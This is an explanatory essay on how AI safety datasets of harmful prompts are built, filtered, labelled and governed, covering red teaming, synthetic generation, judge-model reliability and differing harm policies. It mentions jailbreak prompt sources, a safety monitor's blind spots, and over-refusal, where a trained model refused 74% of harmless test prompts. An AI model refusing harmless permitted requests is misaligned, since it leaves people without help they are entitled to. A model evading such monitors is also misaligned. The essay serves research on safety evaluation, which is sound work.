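# The Ethics of AI Safety Datasets: Synthetic Harmful Prompts, Public Sources and Users' Privacy

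## What is a safety dataset, and where do its prompts come from?

A safety dataset is a collection of prompts, often with answers and labels, that people use to test or train an AI system's handling of harmful requests. A prompt is the text that a user enters into a system such as a chatbot. Most prompts are ordinary, but a few ask for something that the company running the system does not want it to supply, such as a recipe for a weapon or a convincing fraudulent letter. A developer who wants to know in advance how a model will handle such requests needs examples, which can come from people paid to write them, another model, public websites or earlier users' conversations. Each source raises its own moral problems.

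A harmful prompt is a request that, under some stated policy, the model should refuse or handle with special care. Whether a prompt is harmful therefore depends on the policy. A question about lethal drug doses may break the rules of a homework app for children but be routine in a tool for hospital pharmacists. Dataset builders sort prompts into policy categories, which are named classes of harm with written definitions.

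Many harmful prompts come from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly to find its faults. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from military war games, where one team played the enemy, through computer security to AI. A US government glossary entry, NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled setting and with the developers. A discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), contrasts red teaming with benchmark testing. Red teamers change their prompts as they learn where a model is weak, while a benchmark uses the same fixed list for every model. In practice, benchmark prompts often come from red teaming, because the prompts written against one model make a convenient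 list for testing the next.

The field is young. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic review of open safety datasets, found 144 of them, the oldest from June 2018. Researchers had published only 9 by the end of 2020, then added 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024, up to the review's cutoff in mid-December. The earliest datasets tested for gender bias, and broad collections of harmful requests became prominent only in 2022.

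Those counts are now two years old. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, but they stopped collecting once further papers showed no new patterns. Their number is therefore a sample and can't be compared with the earlier one to measure growth. Neither total includes companies' private datasets. Röttger and colleagues found that developers had reported safety test results for 16 of 29 leading models of mid-2024, and that for 11 of those 16 they had relied at least partly on undisclosed data.

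### Testing, training and screening

Most open datasets are for testing. Röttger and colleagues put 112 of their 144 datasets in this group. A tester feeds each prompt to a model, and a person or a judge model (a general language model following written instructions) scores the answers. Ofcom describes an early benchmark from ML Commons, an industry and academic group, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. A good test also includes harmless requests that look harmful, because a model can score perfectly on the harmful ones by refusing everything. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

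Developers also use the datasets to train a model to refuse. They show it harmful prompts, each with either the answer it should give or two answers with the better one marked. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical model, researchers created about 10,000 hostile queries in Chinese, including requests for unauthorised prescriptions, and used them to strengthen its refusals.

A third use is to train a safety classifier, a separate model that sorts prompts or answers into allowed and disallowed, or into policy categories. A company can place one between its users and its main model. Training a classifier takes far more examples than testing a model does. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets with up to a million labels each to train probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One dataset pairs each harmful request with a harmless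 one that shares as many of its words as possible, such as a request about forging banknotes with one about printing stage money. Wu and Wei did this because a crude word-counting program could guess the labels in many public datasets, and a classifier trained on such data may learn to recognise alarming words rather than harm.

The size of a dataset matters for the ethics. A few researchers can write a 200-prompt test in a week and read every line. Training a classifier can take a million prompts, too many to write by hand, so builders tend to generate prompts or reuse ones that other people have already collected.

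### What one record contains

The record below is invented. A real dataset would hold the full wording of the prompt, where this one has only a description.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for a message that impersonates a bank in order to obtain a customer's password |
| Policy category | Fraud and deception |
| Source | Synthetic, generated from the category's written definition |
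| Answer | A refusal |
| Label | Prompt disallowed; answer acceptable |
| Severity | 3 out of 5 |

Many datasets lack the severity field. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and that only 14 gave a principled reason for the levels they chose, without which a rating is just somebody's impression.

The prompt, the answer and the label carry different risks. A prompt is usually only a question, and reading a request for a weapon recipe does not teach anyone the recipe. But some prompts are jailbreaks, worded to get past a model's safeguards, and readers can use them for that purpose. A prompt that a real user typed may also contain the user's name, illness or employer.

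Answers are more dangerous when the model complied, because the dataset then contains the harmful instructions themselves. They can also be used to train other models. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) fine-tuned models on the unsafe answers in open datasets to study a defence, but anyone who downloads the same files could train on them for malicious purposes.

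A label contains almost nothing a stranger could misuse, but it can be wrong, and someone may have had to read the material to produce it. A wrong label can teach a classifier to block a harmless question or let a harmful one through. According to *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), human annotators labelled the answers in two widely used datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, while a jury of language models produced some of the labels in a third, Aegis 2.0.

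A single row of Aegis 2.0 can also combine material from different sources. According to *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026), the dataset's prompts came from several sources, including an Anthropic red-teaming collection and a family of jailbreaks known as "Do Anything Now", while Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote the answers. Asking whether such a dataset is synthetic therefore involves three questions, and the answers can differ within one row.

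### Four sources of prompts

Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a fee, write some of the prompts, but researchers more often write them. Röttger and colleagues found that about half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Some teams also pay specialists. The SafeMed-R1 team paid 160 physicians from 14 specialties, though to review material rather than to invent attacks.

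A synthetic prompt is one written by a model rather than by a person with a purpose of their own. The dataset's builder usually gives the model a seed, which may be a real example, an invented one or just a description. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) used written specifications of each category as seeds, and the model turned them into harmful requests in Chinese and English, some as single questions and some as longer dialogues. In an older technique, people write the wording and a machine combines it into many prompts. One bias test in the review by Röttger and colleagues combined 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptive terms to make 459,800 cases.

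Prompts also come from public sources. RealToxicityPrompts, an influential early set, consists of 100,000 snippets that researchers took from web text because language models tended to continue them offensively. Jailbreaks that people share online are another source, and Wu and Wei used 257 public templates.

The last source is production conversations, the real exchanges between users and a deployed AI product. Röttger and colleagues found very few open datasets made of them. Later dataset builders draw heavily on two such datasets, ToxicChat and WildChat.

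| | Paid writers | Generating models | Public places | Users' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose words are these?** | A researcher's, a crowdworker's or an expert's | A model's, though the seed may be a person's | Those of whoever posted them | Those of someone using a product for their own ends |
| **Did they agree?** | Yes, if the employer explained the job | There is nobody to ask, unless a seed came from a person | Seldom to this use | To the product's terms, which may or may not cover it |
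| **Who had to read them?** | The writer, then any labellers | Possibly nobody; in careful projects, people who check samples | Collectors and labellers | Labellers, who may see private matters as well as harmful ones |
| **How realistic are they?** | Variable, and often blunter than real misuse | Variable, and often tidier than real speech | Real words, but often addressed to other people and not to an AI | The closest to real use, at least for that product's users |
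| **What could a stranger do with them?** | Test a model, or attack one | The same, with more material | Little that was impossible before, but with less searching | The same as with written prompts, and perhaps identify someone |

### What "synthetic" leaves open

The first two rows show why generated prompts are attractive. If no person wrote the words, nobody's privacy is at stake and nobody needs to consent. This is part of the case for *STELLAR-E* (2026), a system for generating test data that lets a company build tests for its own field and language without using sensitive real data.

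The other three rows are harder. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents that operate software will go along with workplace wrongdoing, such as fraud or discrimination, in five languages. All of its content is synthetic, with no user data. Its developers still call the content "ethically sensitive" and ask people not to use it to train models to commit the violations it describes, but they can't enforce this because the dataset is on an open website under a permissive licence. They also report that the translations had no systematic bilingual review. This spared people from reading unpleasant material, but it also means nobody can be sure how well the prompts work in each language.

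A prompt's source is not a reliable guide to its realism. Röttger and colleagues doubted that generated text could match the "messiness" of real conversations. But hand-written prompts can be artificial too, and the reviewers noted that one set of 200 generated questions closely resembled a well-known set written by people. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard test sets, are full of phrases that openly announce a crime, which real wrongdoers would rarely type. Language also limits realism, since 113 of the 144 datasets in the 2024 review were in English only. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) still cites that figure as evidence of a gap.

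It is hard to say how much of the field is synthetic today. Röttger and colleagues counted 21 fully synthetic datasets among the 102 released in 2023 and 2024, about a fifth, and most of the 21 were generated by a version of GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) describes safety datasets as "usually" generated by language models. This fits a trend toward synthetic data, but it is a remark in a survey of related work, not a count. Röttger and colleagues' figure also leaves out datasets in which a model expanded or reworded something a person had written, and those may be more important.

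Dataset builders now routinely reuse one another's data, and each reuse puts another step between the people who typed the prompts and the people who use them. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets took material from older ones; in 2024, 34 of 59 did. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pools prompts from seven public collections, including WildChat, to study how reasoning models fail. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges nine datasets into 32,460 samples, 4,984 of them from ToxicChat, and relabels them all.

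To make their pairs of harmful and harmless requests, Wu and Wei took requests from 31 public sources, including ToxicChat and the prompts that people wrote for Anthropic's early red teaming. They then had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite each one as a real person might type it. Claude wrote the sentences in the finished dataset, but some of them exist only because a particular person once asked a chatbot for something. Calling the dataset "synthetic" does not settle whether anyone needed that person's permission.

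## How are synthetic harmful prompts made and filtered?

A team that makes synthetic harmful prompts usually starts with a written policy. A model then writes the prompts, software removes near-copies, and other models discard the failures and label the rest. Finally, people usually read a sample. Every step involves a choice that can skew the dataset, and later steps can't always correct earlier mistakes.

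### From a policy to a prompt

The policy has to be specific enough for a model to follow. For *Beyond Binary Labels*, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent took 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in the EU, the US, China and elsewhere. A model merged them into 84 policy categories, and safety experts corrected the drafts. Each category has a definition and lists of prohibited and permitted behaviours. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) split an internal policy into 269 specific risks and prepared two Chinese prompts for each, a question and a statement.

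If the policy leaves out a harm, that harm will be missing from every later step. The Tencent team acknowledges that its model-written definitions may miss rare, new or very local harms. Yang and colleagues keep their policy private, so outsiders can see the labels but can't check them against it. Even people who can read a policy may disagree about where its boundaries should lie.

Next, the builders choose attributes, such as topic, tone, language and type of user, and decide how many prompts should have each. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), an early recipe from Google, combined harmful topics with text formats and regions of the world, but the model's output was uneven. Five regions accounted for 53% of all mentions of regions, and 13 formats appeared in only one prompt each. Reading a few dozen prompts wouldn't reveal this imbalance, but counting the regions and formats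 does.

The mix of invented users can also be unbalanced. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) introduces a set of about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and propaganda. The researchers divided topics into subtopics and specific aims, then had a model write each request in the voice of one of 38 invented people. Only 10 of the 38 are political moderates. A model trained on such data might learn to associate manipulation with radical language and overlook a polite request from a campaign consultant. The researchers did control for length, because models tend to write short prompts by default.

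The builders also need seeds, the example prompts that a model is asked to vary. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for text and images, expanded a small set of carefully chosen seeds in each category. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on safety training in many languages, instead started from 200 requests in HarmBench and 2,500 in another public collection, WildGuardMix. Borrowing seeds saves work, but the new prompts can inherit their faults. For instance, a model asked to vary HarmBench's requests may well keep their openly criminal wording. Seeds taken from real users can also carry private details into the output.

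A model then writes the prompts, unless it refuses. Most commercial models have had safety training, and a request for 300 realistic questions about crime resembles the requests they were trained to refuse. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, ran into this while building a Polish safety classifier. Their target benchmark consisted of commands to a chatbot ("write", "devise", "give a method"), while most of their training text was statements, so they asked an OpenAI model for harmful prompts phrased as commands. They got 340 about crime and 272 about sexual content, after throwing out 12 refusals. For self-harm, the service's content filter blocked all but 14 of 200 requests. The team then wrote lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts and had a program combine them into 200 prompts, rather than trying to get around the filter.

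Dropping the refusals was necessary because they would otherwise have entered the training data labeled as harmful prompts. But refusals tend to be concentrated in the most serious categories, so dropping them leaves gaps there. Prompts assembled from a template are a poor substitute because they all have the same structure. Such refusals are common. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had to write their variations on violent prompts by hand after a model refused several.

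The Polish prompts were still useful. Górski and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags the wrong text. When they removed all synthetic data from training, the average F1 across their five categories dropped from 0.633 to 0.472. Removing only the synthetic crime prompts lowered F1 by 0.046.

I trust the direction of that result more than its size, partly because 505 of the benchmark's 520 prompts concern crime and none is harmless. Górski and colleagues themselves report that, with the settings that gave the finished classifier its best benchmark score, it flagged every harmless text as criminal. They then adjusted the settings using a more balanced set, which reduced false alarms to 5.5% but cut the benchmark score from 0.700 to 0.496.

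A model generating harmful prompts can also comply but soften the request. For the harder part of their dataset, just under a third of the prompts, the Tencent researchers had one model embed harmful requests in ordinary writing tasks and a second model check the results. Of 1,811 attempts, 991 passed the first time. One typical failure kept the topic but removed the harm, for example by asking only for a news headline. Translation can also soften a prompt, so the SingGuard team checks every translated prompt against the policy again.

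### Removing near-copies and failures

Models repeat themselves, so builders compare each new prompt with earlier ones and reject any that is too similar. López-Ávila and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical, for a second dataset called FakeHarm. It contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, which the team uses to train a model not to refuse harmless requests. The prompts come in 18 types, including violent figures of speech, questions about fictional characters and alarming words with an innocent second meaning.

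A low similarity threshold discards prompts that differ by only a few important words. A question about getting rid of old paint and one about getting rid of old paint in a river are worded almost identically, but only the second describes an offence. A high threshold keeps hundreds of rewordings of one idea, which makes a dataset look more varied than it is. López-Ávila and colleagues also compared FakeHarm prompts only within each combination of type and subject, so the same idea could appear again under a different combination.

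Duplicates shared between training and test data are a bigger problem, because a model can score well by memorizing them. Górski and colleagues searched for exact matches and found 899 of the 900 items of a public Polish benchmark in their own training data. They had used the benchmark as a source of training data, so they had to give it up as a test.

After removing near-copies, López-Ávila and colleagues had 12,175 prompts in FakeHarm. They ran these through WildGuard, a public safety classifier, and removed the 157 it classified as really harmful, leaving 12,018. They then had the model they were training answer each remaining prompt, and dropped another 63 because WildGuard could not confirm that the model had given a proper answer. That left 11,955, or 98% of the 12,175.

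The losses were small but uneven. WildGuard rejected 0.8% of the prompts built on words with two meanings, 3.5% of the political metaphors and 6 of the 95 prompts in the style of journalism or satire. Some of these prompts may have been harmful. But they were removed on WildGuard's classification alone, and a classifier that takes a metaphor literally will remove the prompts that FakeHarm is meant to supply. The second check has a similar flaw, because it removes harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses from data meant to correct wrongful refusals.

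The same thing happened on a larger scale with the political requests. The team wanted refusals to train on, so it kept a prompt only if the model produced one. With one attempt per prompt, the model produced no refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.9%). These would have been dropped from the dataset, and López-Ávila and colleagues point out that they may have been the hardest. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced the failures to 79.

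The mix of training data has large effects on the finished model. After training on refusals of political requests alone, the model refused 74% of the 250 harmless prompts in a standard over-refusal test, up from 2%. Adding FakeHarm reduced over-refusal, but it is unclear whether it also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. The paper's main text reports a decrease in that willingness, while one chart caption reports an increase.

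Prompts have to be checked separately from answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven models. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe, usually because a model can handle a harmful request well. Labelling prompts by their answers would therefore mark most harmful prompts as harmless.

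### What a filter costs

Suppose a model generates 10,000 prompts meant to break a policy, and 7,000 of them do. A classifier keeps 90% of those 7,000 and wrongly keeps 15% of the other 3,000.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the policy** | 6,300 | 700 | 7,000 |
| **Does not** | 450 | 2,550 | 3,000 |
| **Total** | 6,750 | 3,250 | 10,000 |

The filter reduced the share of prompts with the wrong label from 30% to 6.7% (450 of 6,750). It also removed 700 correctly labeled prompts, and that number doesn't appear anywhere in the finished dataset.

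Whether the 700 matter depends on which ones they are. Suppose the 7,000 real cases consist of 6,000 blunt requests and 1,000 subtle ones, and the dataset will test a chatbot that wrongly answers 1% of blunt requests and 50% of subtle ones. The table leaves out the 450 mislabelled prompts to keep the sums simple.

| | Blunt prompts | Subtle prompts | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 6,000 | 1,000 | 8.0% |
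| **700 lost evenly** | 5,400 | 900 | 8.0% |
| **700 lost, 600 of them subtle** | 5,900 | 400 | 4.1% |

The filter removes the same number of prompts in the last two rows. The test is accurate when the filter removes prompts evenly, but when it removes mostly subtle ones, the chatbot looks about twice as safe as it is. A training set with the same gap would mostly teach a model about requests it could already recognise.

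Real filters do seem to miss subtle cases. In *GLiGuard* (2026), a study of a small safety classifier, the misses included harmful requests inside long stories, indirect wording with no alarming keywords, and misinformation presented as an ordinary writing job. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) took 647 harmful requests, wrote each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, and compared what monitors flagged with what models answered. The monitors mostly caught requests that the model already refused. The requests a monitor misses overlap with those the model answers, so a filter disproportionately drops the prompts a tester would most want to keep.

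In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) used a model to write requests to a music assistant, based on policies on hate and harm. The requests were written in matched pairs, one violating and one acceptable. The team then excluded every prompt that a model had classified differently from its intended label. This left 256 violating and 462 acceptable prompts in the hate set, and 181 and 290 in the harm set. The team had reason to want clear cases because it was studying how models reason. But as a safety test, the filtered sets would make models look safer than they are, because a model has already recognised every violating prompt in them.

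### How far can anyone trust the judge?

The error rates in the example are invented, and real ones can be worse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a group of models to judge answers to jailbreak prompts. The group passed 16.4% of the hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, and it had the best balance of any combination its developers tried. Answers to jailbreaks are unusually hard to judge, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary prompts. Still, in the example, a filter with these rates would keep 6,989 prompts, 16% of them mislabelled, and lose 1,148 real cases.

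A judge model can fail in ways a trained classifier can't. In early versions of the pipeline for *How I Aligned Your Model*, the judge sometimes explained that a prompt was harmful and then returned the opposite verdict. These contradictions caused most of the early rejections. The developers now ask the judge a separate yes-or-no question about each criterion and combine the answers with ordinary code.

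The percentage of cases on which judges agree can be misleading. In the small pilot reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge model agreed with a human about safety risk in 72% of 54 cases, but it missed all 11 cases the human had marked as risky. Labeling every case "no risk" would have produced 80% agreement. Researchers therefore also report agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from guessing.

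Vishnubhotla and colleagues, working for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gave six judge models the same answers to assess. The judges agreed reasonably well on violence and other overt harms. They agreed 74% of the time on advice in fields such as finance and on automated decisions about people, but after correction this was no better than chance. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges, some of them trained classifiers, on answers to adversarial prompts. Their corrected agreement was low, but the differences were systematic. A judge that checks whether the model complied will keep disagreeing with one that checks whether the text belongs to a listed category of harm.

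The Tencent researchers measured classifiers and judge models against people. Three experts labelled 236 answers independently, and all three agreed on 98% of them.

| Study | What was compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Labels* | Safety classifiers with people | 69–87% | |
| | Judge models with a short general instruction, with people | 81–87% | |
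| | Judge models with a checklist written for each prompt, with people | 89–95% | |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Six judge models with one another, overt harms | 92% | 0.60 |
| | The same six, regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| *Do Encoders Suffice?* | Seven judges with one another, adversarial prompts | | 0.23 |
| *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* | One judge model with one person, safety risk | 72% | 0.14 |

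The checklists helped all three judge models that the Tencent team tried. Giving the judges the full definition of the policy category instead of a checklist made little difference and sometimes lowered agreement slightly. This is apparently because judges given a general rule must still work out what counts as a violation in each case, and they disagree about that.

Nearly all these figures concern answers, but a dataset builder also needs labels for prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the two kinds of tool on prompts. LlamaGuard 4, a widely used classifier, rated 16 of 56 prompts about overt harms as safe, while none of the six judge models rated more than 4 of them safe. Part of the gap may arise because the judges could label a prompt "dual-use" and LlamaGuard couldn't. Even so, filtering with LlamaGuard alone would have removed more than a quarter of these prompts. The judges'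 ratings also differed widely on the advice prompts, with one judge rating 13% safe and another 81%.

The result can depend almost entirely on which model is the judge. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models on conversations between people and a companion chatbot. One model labelled 417 of 465 safe conversations (90%) as harmful, while another labelled about 3% of them as harmful.

### When related models check one another

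Suppose a builder filters generated prompts with a classifier that doesn't recognise threats made in coded language. The filter removes these threats, so a chatbot trained on the remaining prompts never learns about them. The builder then uses the same classifier to grade the chatbot's answers, and it finds nothing wrong with the replies to coded threats. Every score in the report is excellent because the filtering and the grading both miss the same threats.

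Perspective API is a free Google tool that scores text for toxicity and is due to close at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter training text in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. The tool systematically missed hate speech that relies on background knowledge, so models could produce such speech and still get good scores. Google also retrained it without clear notice. The paper cites a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which a later version labelled 49% fewer of the same prompts toxic.

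Some newer projects also have the problem of using the same model at two stages. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard both to filter their training data and to count the trained model's refusals, and they list this as a limitation. They scored harmful content with a different classifier, which helps. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Hy3 wrote the checklists and was also the judge that agreed best with people when using them. Hy3 may simply be a good judge. The other two models also improved with its checklists, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on a model using checklists it wrote itself.

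The usual precaution is to generate with one family of models and judge with another. *How I Aligned Your Model* does this, and also flags the one tested model that comes from the judge's family. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, checks for favouritism directly. It compares the scores of model families that took part in filtering with those of families that didn't, and tests whether models do better on conversations written by their own family.

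Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent, however, because they can pick up the same mistakes from the same public data. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the WildGuard classifier, also supplied seeds for *How I Aligned Your Model* and training examples for some of the monitors in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

### What people can find in a sample

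A person who reads prompts without seeing the machine's labels can provide an independent check, if the sample is well chosen. The Tencent team had experts read 336 prompts, four from each of the 84 categories, and the experts judged 324 (96.4%) fit for use. This is good evidence about the dataset as a whole but weak evidence about any one category, because if a fifth of a category's prompts were bad, a sample of four would miss all of them about 41% of the time. The standard was also fairly generous, since a prompt passed if answering it directly could produce prohibited content, even where a safe partial answer was possible.

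Readers of the kept prompts can't see what the filter rejected. In the worked example, 300 prompts drawn at random from the kept set would contain about 20 with the wrong label. Another 300 from the rejected set would contain about 65 real violations, and a reader would soon notice if most of them were subtle. Builders rarely report checking such samples, which costs money and strains the people who read them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-checked labels to show that judges often do little better than chance under adversarial conditions. Yet even this study limited human labelling to answers that an automatic judge had already flagged, so its labels can reveal false alarms but not what that judge missed.

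Some teams save effort by having people review only the cases on which their models disagree. This misses the errors that the models share, which are the kind that circular checking produces. Yang and colleagues had models settle the labels first, then gave three experts samples from different parts of the dataset to label blind. They also kept a "disputed" label for cases without a stable answer.

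Human labels need checking too. *GLiGuard* reports that existing datasets contain harmless prompts marked as harmful, including a business phrase about wiping out the competition and a request for the personal data of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character. A second reader would probably have caught both errors. But rereading the prompts cannot reveal those that the generator refused to write, or harms missing from the policy. To find these gaps, someone has to compare the finished dataset with the original plan, category by category, and with harmful requests from other sources.

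## Who decides which prompts count as harmful?

A safety dataset is policy-aligned when its labels follow a particular written policy. This makes the labels more consistent, but they can still be wrong if the policy is poor or suits only one product.

Some policies are a company's own rules. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, separated harassment from hate partly to fit the "organizational values" of their employer, the chipmaker NVIDIA. Others are industry standards, such as *AILuminate* (2025), in which MLCommons defines 12 hazard categories for testing chatbots. A policy can also follow the law, and one researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about testing models against the EU's AI Act. Finally, a policy can express a community's judgment. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating.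 A classifier built for that forum would flag those posts even though cheating in a game is usually neither illegal nor dangerous.

### One question about cannabis

When an adult asks a chatbot how to grow a cannabis plant at home without saying where they live, the prompt could be a gardening question or a request for help with a crime, depending on the local law.

*AILuminate* lists "unlawfully creating or using regulated substances" among nonviolent crimes, so the result depends on the law. But version 1.0 applies one policy to every country, and it is unclear whose law counts. This will matter more as the benchmark spreads. It now covers English and French, and MLCommons is developing Chinese and Hindi versions. Annotators judge the chatbot's answer, not the question. They assume good intentions in ambiguous cases and accept general information that a search engine would supply, so a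 short overview of growing cannabis would probably pass. A detailed plan might not, because under the guidance even assembling public information into a plan of action can break the rules.

Meta based the categories of its classifier LlamaGuard 4 on the MLCommons scheme, but the definition that NVIDIA reproduces on its page for the model omits the word "unlawfully". It lists "creating or using regulated substances" among drug crimes. Because the heading is still "Non-Violent Crimes", a careful reader might decide that growing a regulated substance legally isn't covered, but a model that applies the example literally would flag a question about growing it even where that is legal.

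*AEGIS* (2024), the forerunner of Aegis 2.0, bars chatbots from helping people create controlled substances only where doing so is illegal, but bars them from helping people use those substances anywhere. Someone in a place where cannabis is legal could therefore get help growing it but not smoking it. The same rule covers tobacco and alcohol, so read literally, it bars a chatbot from recommending a wine. The rule also allows information about manufacture only if it stops short of step-by-step instructions, and it is unclear whether that limit applies where growing is legal.

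OpenAI's moderation classifier has 13 categories, none of them for drugs. The closest is "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. That definition describes giving advice rather than asking for it, but OpenAI's own example, "how to shoplift", reads like a question. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, which OpenAI tells developers to treat as a signal for their own policy. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports that the classifier is less accurate on illicit content than on sexual content.

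| Scheme | Does local law matter? | Likely result for the cannabis question |
|---|---|---|
| *AILuminate* | Yes, but there is one policy for all countries | A general answer passes; a detailed plan may not |
| LlamaGuard 4 | Only through the word "crimes" | May be flagged anywhere |
| *AEGIS* | Yes for growing, no for using | A violation where growing is illegal; unclear elsewhere |
| OpenAI moderation | Only through the word "illicit" | A score, which the developer interprets |

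Some disagreement is to be expected because drug laws vary, but the schemes also differ on matters that have little to do with the law. The hate category in *AILuminate* protects only sensitive personal characteristics, so a chatbot that writes hateful abuse about people in a certain profession doesn't violate it. OpenAI classes hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment. Under *AILuminate*, annotators check answers about voting for a disclaimer and not for accuracy, so a chatbot that correctly states when the polls open but omits the disclaimer gives an unacceptable answer. The elections category of LlamaGuard 4 covers only false information, so the same answer doesn't violate it.

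Two labels can therefore contradict each other without either being a mistake. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image classifiers, labels the same picture differently under different policies. Its policy for all-ages social platforms blocks a picture of cannabis but allows one of beer, while its policy for places where cannabis is legal allows both. A classifier's accuracy means little unless the classifier and the test follow the same policy, which is why Meta omitted rival products from LlamaGuard 4's published results. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which presents a classifier from the Qwen family of models, finds that public datasets label prompts less consistently than answers. This is probably because labellers can see in an answer what information the model gave away, but have to guess from a prompt why the person wanted it.

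### Inherited definitions

Few teams write a definition of harm from scratch. The substances rule in *AEGIS*, which lists illegal drugs, tobacco, alcohol and cannabis, appears almost word for word in *X-Guard* (2025) and *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025). A team that copies the rule also adopts its odd treatment of wine, perhaps without noticing.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who decide which prompts count as harmful. To find them, the researchers searched two public repositories for red-teaming datasets, identified 107 suitable practitioners, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Twelve participants had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. They worked in eight countries, 15 were PhD students, and all were trained in computer science.

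Nineteen of the 22 worked on single-turn prompts, meaning one request and one answer. Only three studied longer conversations, in which someone can reach a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking questions. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, although some saw the need. One said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional, and suggested also working with humanities and social science scholars.

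Their training also affected what they thought the job was. Twenty treated red teaming as a search for as many successful attacks as possible, and two treated it as a way of detecting inappropriate content. Someone searching for attacks needs a definition of success but has little reason to question it.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners who reused datasets rarely challenged the definitions of harm that came with them. Some took requests from AdvBench, and others took the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails. One practitioner selected prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool and then kept those whose answers Meta's Llama Guard classed as harmful, so two companies' policies determined what went into the dataset. Another did remove 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. A practitioner who was doing his research in a foreign country struggled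 to label prompts about smoking cannabis because the laws there differed from those at home.

Practitioners who created datasets had more freedom but relied on their own judgment. One team collected social stigmas by asking people and reading the literature, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Another practitioner fixed 22 categories before testing, while a third read real conversations first and then sorted them into six types of risk. Sorting conversations after reading them can catch unexpected harms, but the result depends heavily on who does the sorting.

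Only three of the study's 22 participants came from industry, although industry had a part in 53 of the 107 datasets and repositories on the original list. The interviews therefore reveal little about the teams that write rules for large commercial products, and those teams may well include lawyers or child-protection specialists. The sample also favours popular public datasets, and interviews record what people say they do, so the counts describe only these participants. Some projects do bring in outsiders, as the SafeMed-R1 team did with its physicians. The finding about inherited definitions is stronger than the counts because anyone can confirm it by comparing published policies.

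The harms a team looks for also depend on who is on it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, reviewed six public accounts of red-teaming exercises. Crowdworkers with limited time often returned to the kinds of harm that were easiest to provoke, while specialists chose different risks and explored them in more depth. A category may therefore have few prompts because it was hard to test rather than because it matters less.

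### What written categories are good for

Without a written policy, each labeller would decide what seems harmful. A person whose request the system refuses would have no rule to appeal to, and a critic would have nothing specific to criticise. Published definitions let readers notice that "unlawfully" is missing from one version of a rule. They also let López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the elections category in LlamaGuard 3 covers false information about voting but not political manipulation.

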